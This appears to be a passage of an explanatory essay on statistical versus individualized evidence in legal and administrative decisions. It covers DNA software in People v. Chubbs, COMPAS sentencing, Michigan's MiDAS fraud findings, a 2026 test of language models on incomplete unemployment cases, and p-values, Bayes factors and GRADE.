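A witness may sincerely say that a bus was blue when it was red. Smith argues that the causal and sensitivity accounts give the wrong result in this case, and Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) agree in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*. No blue bus caused the testimony, and the witness said "blue" even though the bus was red. Under these accounts, the testimony would therefore not be individualized, although courts accept this kind of evidence. A judge would also have to know what happened before deciding whether the evidence was of the right kind.

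| Account | Market share in Blue Bus | Witness who is right | Witness who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link, read strictly | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Sensitivity, read strictly | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Normic support | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Full knowledge of liability | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The objection defeats only the strict versions of the two accounts. Both can avoid it by asking what would follow if the claim were true. Enoch and colleagues can say that evidence is individualized if it would be sensitive were the claim true. Thomson already allows for false claims, since she says that individualized evidence that a taxi caused an accident is compatible with no taxi having caused it. On this reading, the judge asks whether the bus being blue would explain the testimony, and can answer without knowing its colour.

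### Whether the intuition is a bias

Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, disputes the intuition that statistical evidence is insufficient for a verdict. Others who defend thresholds point to research showing that eyewitnesses are often unreliable and easy to influence, and argue that excluding good statistics makes verdicts less accurate.

Rejecting market-share evidence can make verdicts much less accurate. Suppose 1,000 accidents resemble the one in the Blue Bus case, and the company caused 800 of them. Courts would wrongly clear the company 800 times if they always rejected the evidence, but wrongly blame it only 200 times if they always accepted it. Yet courts are willing to accept identifications from witnesses who are right 70% of the time, which would produce 300 mistakes in 1,000 cases.

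However, the total does not show who pays for the mistakes. Blue Bus would pay for all 1,000 accidents, including the 200 that its rival caused, so the rival would have less reason to drive safely. This explains the reluctance in Blue Bus better than in Gatecrasher, where no competitor escapes liability. Thomson's more general reply to the accuracy argument is that people who want individualized evidence may want some assurance that a correct verdict would not be just luck, even if they do not believe such evidence is more reliable.

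Another defence keeps the threshold but changes how courts calculate the probability. Chad Lee-Stronach combines Thomson's causal account with formal methods of causal inference and argues that standards of proof can be probability thresholds if the probabilities rest on more than statistics. In Blue Bus, a causal model might include which companies use that street at that hour and how safely their drivers drive. The court would then have to investigate the accident instead of relying on the companies' market shares.

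Smith draws the more radical conclusion from the puzzles that if bare statistics cannot win a case for a plaintiff, they should not win one for a defendant either. Smith argues that civil courts should treat the two sides equally, apart from the plaintiff's initial burden of proof. Suppose a witness who identifies bus colours correctly 80% of the time says the bus was blue, but only 10% of buses are blue. The odds that it was blue are 1 to 9 before the testimony and 4 to 9 after it, a probability of about 31%. On Smith's reasoning, the blue-bus company should still lose.

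A benefits agency should not ignore base rates for the sake of consistency, because doing so would hurt honest claimants. The low base rate of fraud is why 73% of the flags in Mrs Hale's case are wrong. The argument from equality is also weaker when one side is a state agency that can stop the other's income. An agency could require both a high enough probability and individualized evidence before it acts against someone.

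### TrueAllele and the DNA match in *People v. Chubbs*

DNA evidence is a test of the distinction because it is both statistical and widely trusted. In 2012, police arrested Martell Chubbs for a 1977 murder in California. The only evidence against him was a "cold hit", a match between DNA from the scene and his profile in a database. The Sorenson laboratory estimated that one in 10,000 Black people would match the sample by chance. Schmidt and colleagues report that TrueAllele, a commercial program, then calculated a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion, meaning that the DNA evidence was that many times more probable if Chubbs was the source than if an unrelated Black person was.

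Schmidt and colleagues assume that the killer could have been any of about 800,000 Black men in California, which makes the prior odds roughly 800,000 to 1 against it being Chubbs. With TrueAllele's likelihood ratio, the probability that he was the source exceeds 99.9999999999%. Sorenson's figure gives a likelihood ratio of 10,000 and a probability of only 1.2%. The case against Chubbs therefore depended on the software being right. He pleaded no contest in 2016, so no jury tested it.

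Schmidt and colleagues assume that TrueAllele's figure is correct and ask whether the match would be individualized evidence. Smith is doubtful about cold hits, because a coincidental match, however unlikely, would need no special explanation. Schmidt and colleagues reply that evidence normally supports the claim that best explains it, and that the best explanation of the match is that Chubbs left the DNA. That explanation involves one chain of events, while the alternative requires an unknown killer who happens to share his DNA profile.

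They limit the argument to extreme probabilities. If the match made Chubbs only 95% likely to be the source, they say, other people might well match too, and the evidence would not be individualized. But this does not fit their own method of calculation, because at 95% the expected number of other matching people in the pool of suspects is only about 0.05, and a second match would still be quite a coincidence. The difference between the two cases seems to be one of probability, which the normic account was supposed not to rely on. They reply that probability can affect which explanation is best without being the same thing as explanation, but they give no cut-off.

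Thomson's account more clearly separates the kind of evidence from its strength. If Chubbs had left the DNA, that would explain the match, whether the match made him 95% or 99.9999999999% likely to be the source. The evidence has the right kind of link in both cases, and the court can then ask how strong it is.

The answer to that second question must account for the reliability of the whole procedure. If mistakes in handling samples or in the software produced a false match for one innocent person in 100,000, the likelihood ratio could not exceed about 100,000, whatever number the program printed. With the same pool of suspects, the probability that Chubbs was the source would be at most 11%. Schmidt and colleagues warn that trade secrecy keeps defendants from examining such software. Some US appeals courts nevertheless accept an uncorroborated cold hit as sufficient for conviction. A Missouri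 court did so in 2008, based on a one-in-a-quintillion chance that somebody else was the source.

### COMPAS in *State v. Loomis*

The other program that Schmidt and colleagues examine, COMPAS, predicts whether defendants will commit new crimes. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, partly because COMPAS rated him likely to reoffend. Prosecutors had accused him of taking part in a drive-by shooting, and he admitted two lesser charges. COMPAS based its rating on his criminal record and his answers in an interview. Loomis argued that using the rating violated his right to an individualized sentence because it described people like him rather than Loomis himself.

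In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court largely agreed with that description. Justice Bradley wrote that COMPAS compares the offender with "a similar data group" and does not predict the specific likelihood that an individual will reoffend. But the court let the sentence stand because the judge also had individualized information. Schmidt and colleagues worry that a judge may give a seemingly objective score too much weight without being able to see how it was calculated.

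They treat the COMPAS score as bare statistics. If someone with a high score never offends again, nothing unusual has happened, because some people in every high-risk group do not reoffend. They contrast the score with a mother's testimony that her son has used harder drugs for years and come into growing conflict with the law. If he suddenly stopped offending, there would have to be some explanation, such as a religious conversion or a stable relationship.

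One objection is that courts admit some evidence at sentencing that they would exclude when deciding guilt, so bare statistics might be acceptable at sentencing too. Schmidt and colleagues reply that a longer sentence also needs to be fair to the person who serves it, and that a convict who will receive a high score whatever he does has less reason to change. The second point depends on which risk factors the score uses, since some can change.

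The mother's testimony also relies on a generalization. Her prediction makes sense only because people in such a decline often keep offending, and she may be wrong more often than COMPAS. Schmidt and colleagues accept that individualized evidence can be unreliable. Their preference for her testimony has to rest on fairness, because they have not shown that it leads to more accurate sentences.

### Whether hundreds of features make a prediction individual

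Every person belongs to many groups, and the probability assigned to a person depends on which group the analyst chooses. This is called the reference class problem. Suppose 3% of smokers and 0.1% of regular exercisers have lung cancer. Neither figure gives the risk for a smoker who exercises. COMPAS can use up to 137 pieces of information about a person, but its estimates still depend on the choice of group.

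The problem arose in the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, whom officers arrested at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in his digestive tract. He had made seven earlier trips, and prosecutors wanted his sentence to include the heroin from those too. Their expert used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers arrested at the same airport, and calculated a 99% chance that Shonubi had carried at least 2,090.2 grams on the earlier trips. An appeals court sent the case back because the figures concerned drug trafficking generally and not Shonubi specifically. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector, and the statistics gave no basis for choosing whether to compare him with smugglers at the airport or with toll collectors.

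Using the narrowest group with reliable data is a natural solution, but groups shrink quickly as features are added. Twenty yes-or-no features create more than a million possible combinations, so most would match no one in a database of 100,000 people. A model with 137 features has to estimate a person's risk from people who differ from them in some respects, and its designers must decide which differences matter. Two models with similar overall accuracy can therefore give the same person different scores.

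Extra features may not improve the prediction. Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* cites a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid in which a model with seven features performed about as well as COMPAS, which was accurate about two-thirds of the time. A model that used only age and number of previous convictions did at least as well.

What the features record matters more than how many there are. Three hundred facts about Mrs Hale's age, income and neighbourhood would still only describe the kind of claimant she is. One payroll record that lists her partner at her address would be individualized evidence, because his living there would explain the record. An automated system can find and weigh such evidence.

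Predictions are more difficult, because a future crime cannot leave traces in the present. They can use only signs of a common cause or what Thomson calls forward-looking evidence, meaning something that would help cause the event. A defendant's plan to attack a witness is forward-looking evidence, even if a program finds it in his messages.

### Predictors that people can anticipate and avoid

Jorgensen doubts that personalization is what matters. Statistical tools can tailor a sentence very closely to somebody's characteristics and still treat that person unfairly. Jorgensen instead interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a right to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. Crimes by some members of a group do not justify extra costs for the others. On this view, criminal justice agencies may use a predictor only under three conditions:

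- People must be able to control it, not only in theory but with a realistic chance of avoiding it.
- The public must know that the agency uses it, so that people can act on that knowledge and criticize the choice.
- Any extra burdens that people cannot avoid must bring larger benefits to those same people.

These conditions apply from the first police stop onwards. US police generally need "probable cause", a reasonable factual basis for suspicion, to arrest someone or search a home. A model's estimate might be high enough to meet this standard, but Jorgensen would still object if it relied on race, age, neighbourhood, income or friends' arrest records, because law-abiding people should have a fair opportunity to avoid hostile encounters with the police and cannot easily change any of these factors.

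Police and other agencies often want to keep predictors secret so that offenders cannot avoid detection by changing their behavior. Jorgensen replies that this is a problem only when people can easily change the predictor without changing the conduct it is meant to detect. For example, buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate fertilizer is closely connected to the danger because the fertilizer can be used in bombs. Publishing that predictor could discourage bomb-making and help innocent buyers challenge a mistake.

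Machine learning creates a further difficulty because it can find patterns that nobody expected. If a model links buying a particular phone to a higher risk of fraud, last year's buyers become suspects because of a purchase that seemed harmless at the time. Jorgensen compares this to a retroactive law, which people cannot obey because it does not yet exist when they act. The objection applies even if the pattern is real and the model is highly accurate.

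The conditions could make prediction much less useful. Jorgensen accepts that the permitted predictors may have too little value to justify using them against street crime, but sees more promise in using them against white-collar crime and financial fraud. Extra scrutiny for those crimes usually falls on people with resources, for whom it is little more than a hassle.

That exception is hard to extend to benefits fraud, where a wrongly suspected claimant may be unable to pay the rent. Jorgensen's argument concerns criminal law, but its conditions would also be a reasonable test for a benefits agency. The agency could use an undeclared joint tenancy as a predictor if it had told claimants to report joint tenancies. It could not use the fraud rate in Mrs Hale's neighbourhood, because she cannot control what her neighbours do.

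## When a case file is too incomplete to decide

Evidence can concern Mrs Hale's own conduct and still be too incomplete to act on. Suppose an investigator finds a parcel at her flat with her partner's name on it. The parcel is individualized evidence, because his living there would explain it. But the agency has not seen her tenancy agreement or checked whether he pays rent somewhere else. It needs to consider both how probable fraud is given this file and how much of the relevant evidence the file contains.

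### Probability and weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the second quantity weight. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he explains that probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. A relevant new document can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes gives the example of drawing a ball from one of two urns, the first with equal numbers of black and white balls and the second with unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the estimate for the first urn has more weight.

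Statisticians can show a similar difference with a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion. Suppose the agency wants to know what share of claims like Mrs Hale's involve an undeclared partner. If it has investigated ten such claims and found a partner in six of them, Beta(6,4) reasonably describes what it knows. If it has investigated 100 and found a partner in 60 of them, Beta(60,40) does. For Beta(*a*,*b*), the average *m* is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and the standard deviation, which measures the spread around the average, is √[*m*(1 − *m*) / (*a* + *b* + 1)].

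| | Beta(6,4) | Beta(60,40) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Average after one more claim with no partner | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Further claims with no partner, in a row, that would bring the average below 0.5 | 3 | 21 |

Both estimates average 0.6, but three surprises would reverse the first and it would take 21 to reverse the second.

Spread is only a rough guide to weight, however. Keynes points out that more evidence can leave an estimate less certain. If an agency found a partner in nine of ten claims, the standard deviation of its estimate would be 0.09. If the next four claims had no partner, it would rise to 0.12, even though the agency knew more. The spread also reflects evidence about similar claims rather than Mrs Hale's own. After 10,000 investigations of similar claims, it would be about 0.005 even if nobody had looked at her tenancy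 agreement.

Keynes also denies that an argument with more weight is more likely to be right. If the agency acts against Mrs Hale today on a 60% estimate, it has a 40% chance of being wrong, however much evidence the file contains. Weight matters because the agency may be able to postpone its decision.

### Completeness as a separate duty

The legal scholar Dale Nance builds a theory of the burden of proof on this idea. In *Keynesian Weight in Adjudication* (2016), he distinguishes the "principal decision", whether to accept or reject a claim, from the "preemptive decision", whether to postpone that choice and get more evidence. A decision-maker who looks only at the probability makes the principal decision without making the preemptive one.

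In a trial, different people make the two decisions. *Tenacity of Belief* (2016), another chapter of Nance's book, gives the court the duty of ensuring that the evidence is reasonably complete. The fact-finder, who may be a judge or jury, then decides whether that evidence meets a threshold that depends on the costs and benefits of right and wrong verdicts. The fact-finder does not ordinarily assess completeness, because the court's procedures should already have dealt with it.

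An agency that automates its decisions can easily neglect the first of these duties. Software that compares a score with a cut-off does the fact-finder's job. Unless the agency also gives somebody the court's job, it treats a score from a nearly empty file the same as a score from a full one.

The agency might argue that Mrs Hale has the tenancy agreement and should produce it, but a claimant whose letter mentions only "a change in your household" has no reason to think that her tenancy agreement matters. A somewhat similar rule applies in adversarial trials, where Nance notes that a party generally need not produce an item that is reasonably available to its opponent, with special qualifications in criminal cases. However, an opponent in a trial knows what the dispute is about.

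### When another document is worth requesting

"Reasonably complete" needs a stopping point, since an agency could always ask for one more document. Keynes found no clear principle for how much evidence to gather and called the problem "very confusing". One proposal is to wait until further evidence could not overturn the conclusion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there could always be more evidence that would change the estimate.

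A more practical rule, taken from decision theory, is to compare the cost of a document with the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose that wrongly stopping Mrs Hale's payment and wrongly continuing it would each cost 1,000. The probability of fraud is 0.6, and a document that costs 50 would show for certain whether there was fraud.

1. If the agency decides now, it will choose the more probable answer, fraud, and be wrong with probability 0.4. The expected loss is 0.4 × 1,000 = 400.
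2. If it requests the document, it pays 50 and makes no mistake.
3. Requesting the document therefore saves 350 on average, and would be worthwhile at any price below 400.

The document's value of information is the saving before subtracting its price. With these costs, the agency should request the document whenever the probability of fraud is between 5% and 95%. Outside that range, the expected loss from deciding now is less than 50. If the two mistakes do different amounts of harm, the expected loss from deciding now is the smaller of (1 − *p*) × *A* and *p* × *F*, where *A* and *F* are the costs of error defined earlier.

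Most documents do not settle the matter. If a document is right 80% of the time, both when there is fraud and when there isn't, relying on it leaves an expected loss of 200. Adding its price of 50 brings the total to 250, which is still better than 400. A document that is right only 55% of the time is worthless here, because it would move the probability of fraud to about 65% or 55%, and the agency would make the same decision either way. Under this rule, an agency should look for evidence that could change its decision rather than just add documents to the file.

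When an agency decides whether to request a missing document, it must consider the harm done by waiting, including harm to the claimant. A form may cost the agency only a few pounds to send, but a family can lose much more if its benefit is suspended until the answer arrives. The agency also has to estimate what the document is likely to show, and it may have no data for this if it has always decided such cases without the document.

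### Gaps that nobody can fill

Sometimes there is no more evidence to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as an objection to using incompleteness to explain why bare statistics seem inadequate. In Blue Bus, the plaintiff could perhaps have looked for more evidence, so a court can blame her for what is missing. In Gatecrasher and Prisoner, the lack of evidence is part of the situation and nobody's fault.

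Nance's requirement is practical, so a court can meet it in such a case by finding all the evidence it reasonably can. Completeness then does not explain why the spectator at the rodeo should win. The court must apply the threshold and any requirement for individualized evidence, and if the claim remains unproven, it decides against the party with the burden of persuasion.

Treating a gap in the file as evidence goes further than applying that default, but it is sometimes justified. Nance quotes the eighteenth-century judge Geoffrey Gilbert, who thought that failing to produce available evidence creates a presumption that it would have revealed something more. This inference is reasonable only if the person who didn't produce the evidence knew that somebody wanted it and could have supplied it.

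Suppose 80% of fraudulent claimants and 20% of honest ones ignore a questionnaire that reaches them. If it reaches everyone, silence has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of fraud. If it reaches only 30% of each group, 94% of fraudulent claimants and 76% of honest ones will be silent, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. If it reaches nobody, the ratio is 1 and silence is not evidence of fraud.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

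Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency treated silence as proof of intentional fraud. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), ran without human backup from October 1, 2013 to August 7, 2015, according to Government Technology, and went back over cases from as early as 2007. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it followed "logic trees", or fixed rules that the agency had written. The court described how it worked:

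1. MiDAS searched for discrepancies between the wages that employers reported and the benefits that people claimed.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with ten days to answer online or 14 on paper.
3. If no answer arrived in time, it found that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even from claimants who said they had not intended to give false information.
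4. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded repayment, interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. The agency could then take tax refunds and part of the person's wages.

The evidence of overpayment could itself be poor. Another opinion in the litigation, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, describes an "income-spreading" formula that averaged a person's quarterly income over every week of the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks of unemployment.

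The evidence of intent was worse, because MiDAS had no programming to determine whether a claimant meant to mislead. It treated failure to answer a questionnaire as evidence of intent, though many people had no realistic chance to answer. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the system failed to send some questionnaires and posted others to the dormant online accounts of people who had long since stopped claiming. A consultant had advised the agency to have an examiner review the software's recommended decisions and to make clear that the questionnaire was not voluntary. The new form did not warn claimants that failing to answer would lead to a finding of fraud.

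Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, did not answer a questionnaire that the system posted to her account in 2014, almost a year after her benefits ended. In 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She said she had not known about the questionnaire, though she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. Deleting those emails is weak evidence that she had lied to the agency two years earlier.

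Published error rates for MiDAS differ because they describe different sets of cases. In the first review, the state examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of those examined (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). This produced the well-known 93% figure, which the Associated Press (2017) says applied to cases that the computer had decided alone. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) gives a 92% error rate from the state auditor, but that rate was based on appeals, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

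The best count is in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), which covers every unappealed fraud penalty from the period.

| Cases | Number reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% |
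| Final review, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The total is about 44,000 reversed findings, more than twice the 20,000 false accusations that news reports often mention. Some people had more than one case, so the number of people is lower.

The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have, but had not intended to commit fraud. The software often had evidence of the overpayment and almost none of intent. Sending cases to staff reduced the error rate but left it very high. The district court noted that staff could make fraud findings using the same logic trees, and a person who applies a rule that treats silence as intent will reach the same result as a computer.

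Michigan settled two main lawsuits over the system. In a federal case settled in early 2017, it agreed to suspend collection and review the findings. It later agreed to pay $20 million in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Only people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015 could join the class. The claimants' law firm, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, says there were more than 3,000 claimants. A separate $55 million settlement in 2025 concerned repayment of pandemic-era benefits, not MiDAS.

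The *Cahoo* plaintiffs were less successful against two agency supervisors. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that both had immunity (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). It reasoned that no clearly established law forbade what had happened to the four remaining plaintiffs, who could appeal before the state took their money. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

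Michigan also changed its law in two ways. A 2016 act bars penalties based on a discrepancy identified by a computer unless a person has examined evidence that the violation was intentional, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522*. For benefit years from May 2017, Michigan Legislature's *MCL 421.54* requires the agency to have the employer's weekly wage information before it can establish fraud from unreported earnings. The second rule is easier to check because it names a document that must be in the file, and it also rules out relying on a quarterly average alone.

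### Testing whether language models notice missing facts

Language models can read a whole file, but they may decide without the facts they need. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law. The state's labour department gave the researchers access to its staff training materials. In 56% of the questions, the researchers deliberately left out one to four decisive facts, so the correct answer was "inconclusive".

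One example concerns a worker who quit within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. Eligibility depends on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected. Under the state's guide, staff should consider, among other things, whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's. The case description includes the local going rate for the job, but not whether the worker objected or whether the employer cut anyone else's pay.

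The researchers tested four AI systems and gave each the same statutes and official guidance for every question. They then gave three of the systems more detailed instructions, which included answering "inconclusive" when critical information was missing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Complete cases, basic prompt | Incomplete cases, basic prompt | Complete cases, detailed instructions | Incomplete cases, detailed instructions |
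|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

With the basic prompt, the systems were right on only 15% of incomplete cases on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "ineligible" in 94 of 139 such cases, though none contained a disqualifying fact. The prompt probably caused some of the failure, because it called for a "clear determination" and never mentioned that a case could be inconclusive. But a hurried official might well write a similar one.

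The detailed instructions made GPT 5.2 much better at identifying incomplete cases, but worse at deciding complete ones. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the loss from each kind of error. In the earlier example, deciding an incomplete case had an expected loss of 400, and requesting a document had a loss of 50. Raising the score on incomplete cases from 30% to 90% would therefore reduce the expected loss by 210 per incomplete case (0.6 × 350). The extra errors on complete cases would add 8.50 per complete case (0.17 × 50) if they were all needless requests, but 170 if they were all wrong decisions with a loss of 1,000 each. The published scores do not separate these two kinds of error.

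### A staged evidence checklist

Afane and colleagues obtained better results by dividing the work. Their method, Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists (SPEC), first retrieves the relevant law and guidance. Three separate calls to a language model, which the researchers call agents, then work through the case:

1. The first agent lists what the law requires, what the guide says to consider and what past court decisions demand. It does not assess the claim.
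2. The second compares each item with the stated facts. It either marks the item as satisfied and quotes the supporting passage, or marks it as unaddressed and judges whether the gap could change the outcome. A conflict between the worker's account and the employer's counts as a critical gap.
3. The third reviews both earlier stages and can overturn them. If a critical gap remains, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts that somebody needs to find. Otherwise it decides the claim.

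If *R* is the set of requirements and *F* the set of facts, the gap *G* contains every requirement in *R* that *F* does not satisfy, and the system may decide only when *G* is empty. This definition is too broad if read literally, because it includes requirements that the facts show to be unmet, which are reasons to refuse the claim rather than gaps in the file. The method still decided 90% of clearly ineligible cases correctly, so the agents seem to have distinguished the two, but a written rule should label each requirement "satisfied", "disproved" or "unknown".

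SPEC used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was right on 89% of both complete and incomplete cases. With detailed instructions, the same model was right on 90% of complete cases but only 44% of incomplete ones. The gain on incomplete cases therefore came from SPEC's procedure.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time.

| Version | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
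| Full method | 89% | 89% |
| No separate checklist stage | 85% | 73% |
| No separate review stage | 85% | 70% |
| All three stages in one step | 83% | 75% |
| Fixed prompts for every question | 86% | 83% |

Afane and colleagues conclude that the reviewer contributes most to finding gaps. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because the difference between 70% and 75% is only about seven questions. The results better support keeping all three stages separate, since merging any of them lowered scores on incomplete cases by at least 14 percentage points.

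How much SPEC helps depends on the share of incomplete cases. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which human adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims, and suggest that SPEC's advantage would probably be even larger in practice. That holds against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with detailed instructions, but not against GPT 5.2. In the experiment, GPT 5.2 with instructions was right on 80% of all cases and SPEC on 89%. If 87% of cases were incomplete, and each system's accuracy on complete and incomplete cases stayed the same, GPT 5.2 would be right on about 87% and SPEC on 89%.

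The researchers made the incomplete cases by removing facts from complete ones. Real files also contain vague statements, contradictory accounts and facts whose relevance is disputed, and SPEC may perform worse on those. The test covered one area of law in one state, and the method depends on an official guide that states what staff need to know. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the percentages do not describe current systems.

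SPEC would have stopped a case like those in Michigan if its checklist had included intent, because an unanswered questionnaire does not establish what a claimant meant to do. But SPEC only identifies the missing fact. It does not weigh the effort of finding that fact against the harm of a mistake, and it has no default decision for when the fact is never found.

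## Scientific thresholds and reporting standards

SPEC answered 89% of the Colorado questions correctly, but a different 250 questions would have given a somewhat different score. Scientists often face this problem when deciding whether a result is strong enough to support a general claim, such as that a drug works or that a model predicts fraud. Their standards therefore apply more to system evidence than to the evidence in one person's file.

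### What a p-value shows

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a "null hypothesis" is true. The null hypothesis is usually that there is no effect or no difference. Suppose a statistician compares claimants who moved house last year with those who did not, and finds more fraud among the movers, with p = 0.03. If the two groups had the same underlying fraud rate, a difference at least this large would appear in 3% of such samples. Researchers in many fields call a result "statistically significant" if p is below 0.05.

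The p-value of 0.03 is calculated on the assumption that the groups have the same fraud rate, so it is not the probability that they do. People misread "5% false positives" in a similar way.

A p-value also does not show whether a difference is large enough to matter. Suppose an agency compares two groups of 500,000 claimants and finds fraud rates of 2.2% and 2.3%. The p-value is below 0.001, so the difference is probably real. But membership of the second group is very weak evidence that a particular claimant committed fraud, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02, compared with 18 for the flag on Mrs Hale's claim.

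A p-value above 0.05 does not show that there is no difference. If an auditor tests a model on 40 people and finds no statistically significant gap between its error rates for men and women, the sample may have been too small to detect a real one.

### Why a significant result can still probably be false

Suppose a statistician tests 1,000 possible predictors of benefit fraud, of which only 40 predict it. Each test has 80% power, meaning it detects a real predictor 80% of the time.

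1. Of the 40 real predictors, 32 produce significant results.
2. Of the 960 useless ones, 5% also produce significant results by chance, which makes 48.
3. The statistician therefore has 80 significant results, and only 32 of them (40%) are real.

A significant result in this example is more likely to be false than true, even though the statistician did nothing wrong. In 2018, the economist Daniel Benjamin and 71 colleagues proposed lowering the threshold for claims of new discoveries to 0.005 and calling results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". The table shows the effect the lower threshold would have.

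| Threshold | Real predictors found | Useless predictors that pass | Share of significant results that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| 0.005, same sample size | 20 | 5 | 81% |
| 0.005, sample 70% larger | 32 | 5 | 87% |

The stricter threshold removes most of the false results, but the statistician must either collect 70% more data or miss half of the real predictors. Daniël Lakens and colleagues objected that no single threshold suits every study and argued that researchers should justify the one they choose.

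The calculation also assumes that the statistician runs each test once. If they tried five independent versions of each test and kept the best result, about 23% of the useless predictors would pass the 0.05 threshold instead of 5%. That would be about 217 false results, and even if the statistician found all 40 real predictors, fewer than one in six significant results would be real. Researchers can guard against this by stating in advance which analysis they will run.

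### Five sigma, Bayes factors and GRADE

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at "five sigma", when a result is five standard deviations from what they would expect without a new particle. Chance alone would produce such a result about once in 3.5 million tries. Physicists search many possible energies for signs of a particle, so they expect to see some large deviations by chance. Earlier three-sigma results have disappeared with more data.

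Even this threshold protects only against chance. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported, at about six sigma, that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. They later found a loose fibre-optic cable that had distorted the timing. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the equipment works and the analysis is sound, so the chance of a mistake in the procedure can be much larger than the p-value. The same limit applied to the DNA match in *People v. Chubbs*.

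A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, so it works like a likelihood ratio. If the first hypothesis allows effects of many sizes, the analyst must average over them, and the factor then depends on which sizes the analyst considered plausible beforehand. On a common scale based on the work of the physicist Harold Jeffreys, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong.

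Statisticians have also worked out how large a Bayes factor a given p-value could represent. For p-values below about 0.37, and under fairly general assumptions, the factor against the null hypothesis is at most

−1 / (*e* × *p* × ln *p*)

where *e* is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. This gives a maximum of about 2.5 for p = 0.05 and about 14 for p = 0.005. In the example above, where 4% of the predictors are real, a result of exactly 0.05 would raise the probability that a predictor is real to at most 9%. The figure of 40% is higher because it covers every result below 0.05, including much stronger ones.

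Medical guideline panels often use GRADE to rate the certainty of a whole body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high, and observational studies usually start at low. A panel can lower the rating for five reasons: risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecise results, likely publication bias, and indirectness, which means the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from those the panel cares about. A very large effect can raise the rating.

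| Standard | What it measures | Common bar |
|---|---|---|
| p-value | How often chance would produce such a result if there were no effect | 0.05, or the proposed 0.005 |
| Five sigma | The same, with a much stricter bar | About 1 in 3.5 million |
| Bayes factor | How much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another | 10 for "strong" evidence |
| GRADE | How certain a panel can be about an effect, given all the studies | No fixed bar |

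Of these standards, GRADE comes closest to what an agency needs when it buys a model. If a fraud model's excellent results came from another country, a panel using GRADE would lower the certainty rating of that evidence for indirectness. Panels also rate the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence, so they can recommend a cheap and harmless treatment on weak evidence.

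### Inductive risk

Statistics alone cannot determine where any of these bars should be. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists must therefore make value judgments:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. Scientists must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be.

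Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. The first needs much stronger evidence because a mistake could kill people. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Rudner's fourth step is the scientific counterpart of the cost-ratio threshold for legal verdicts.

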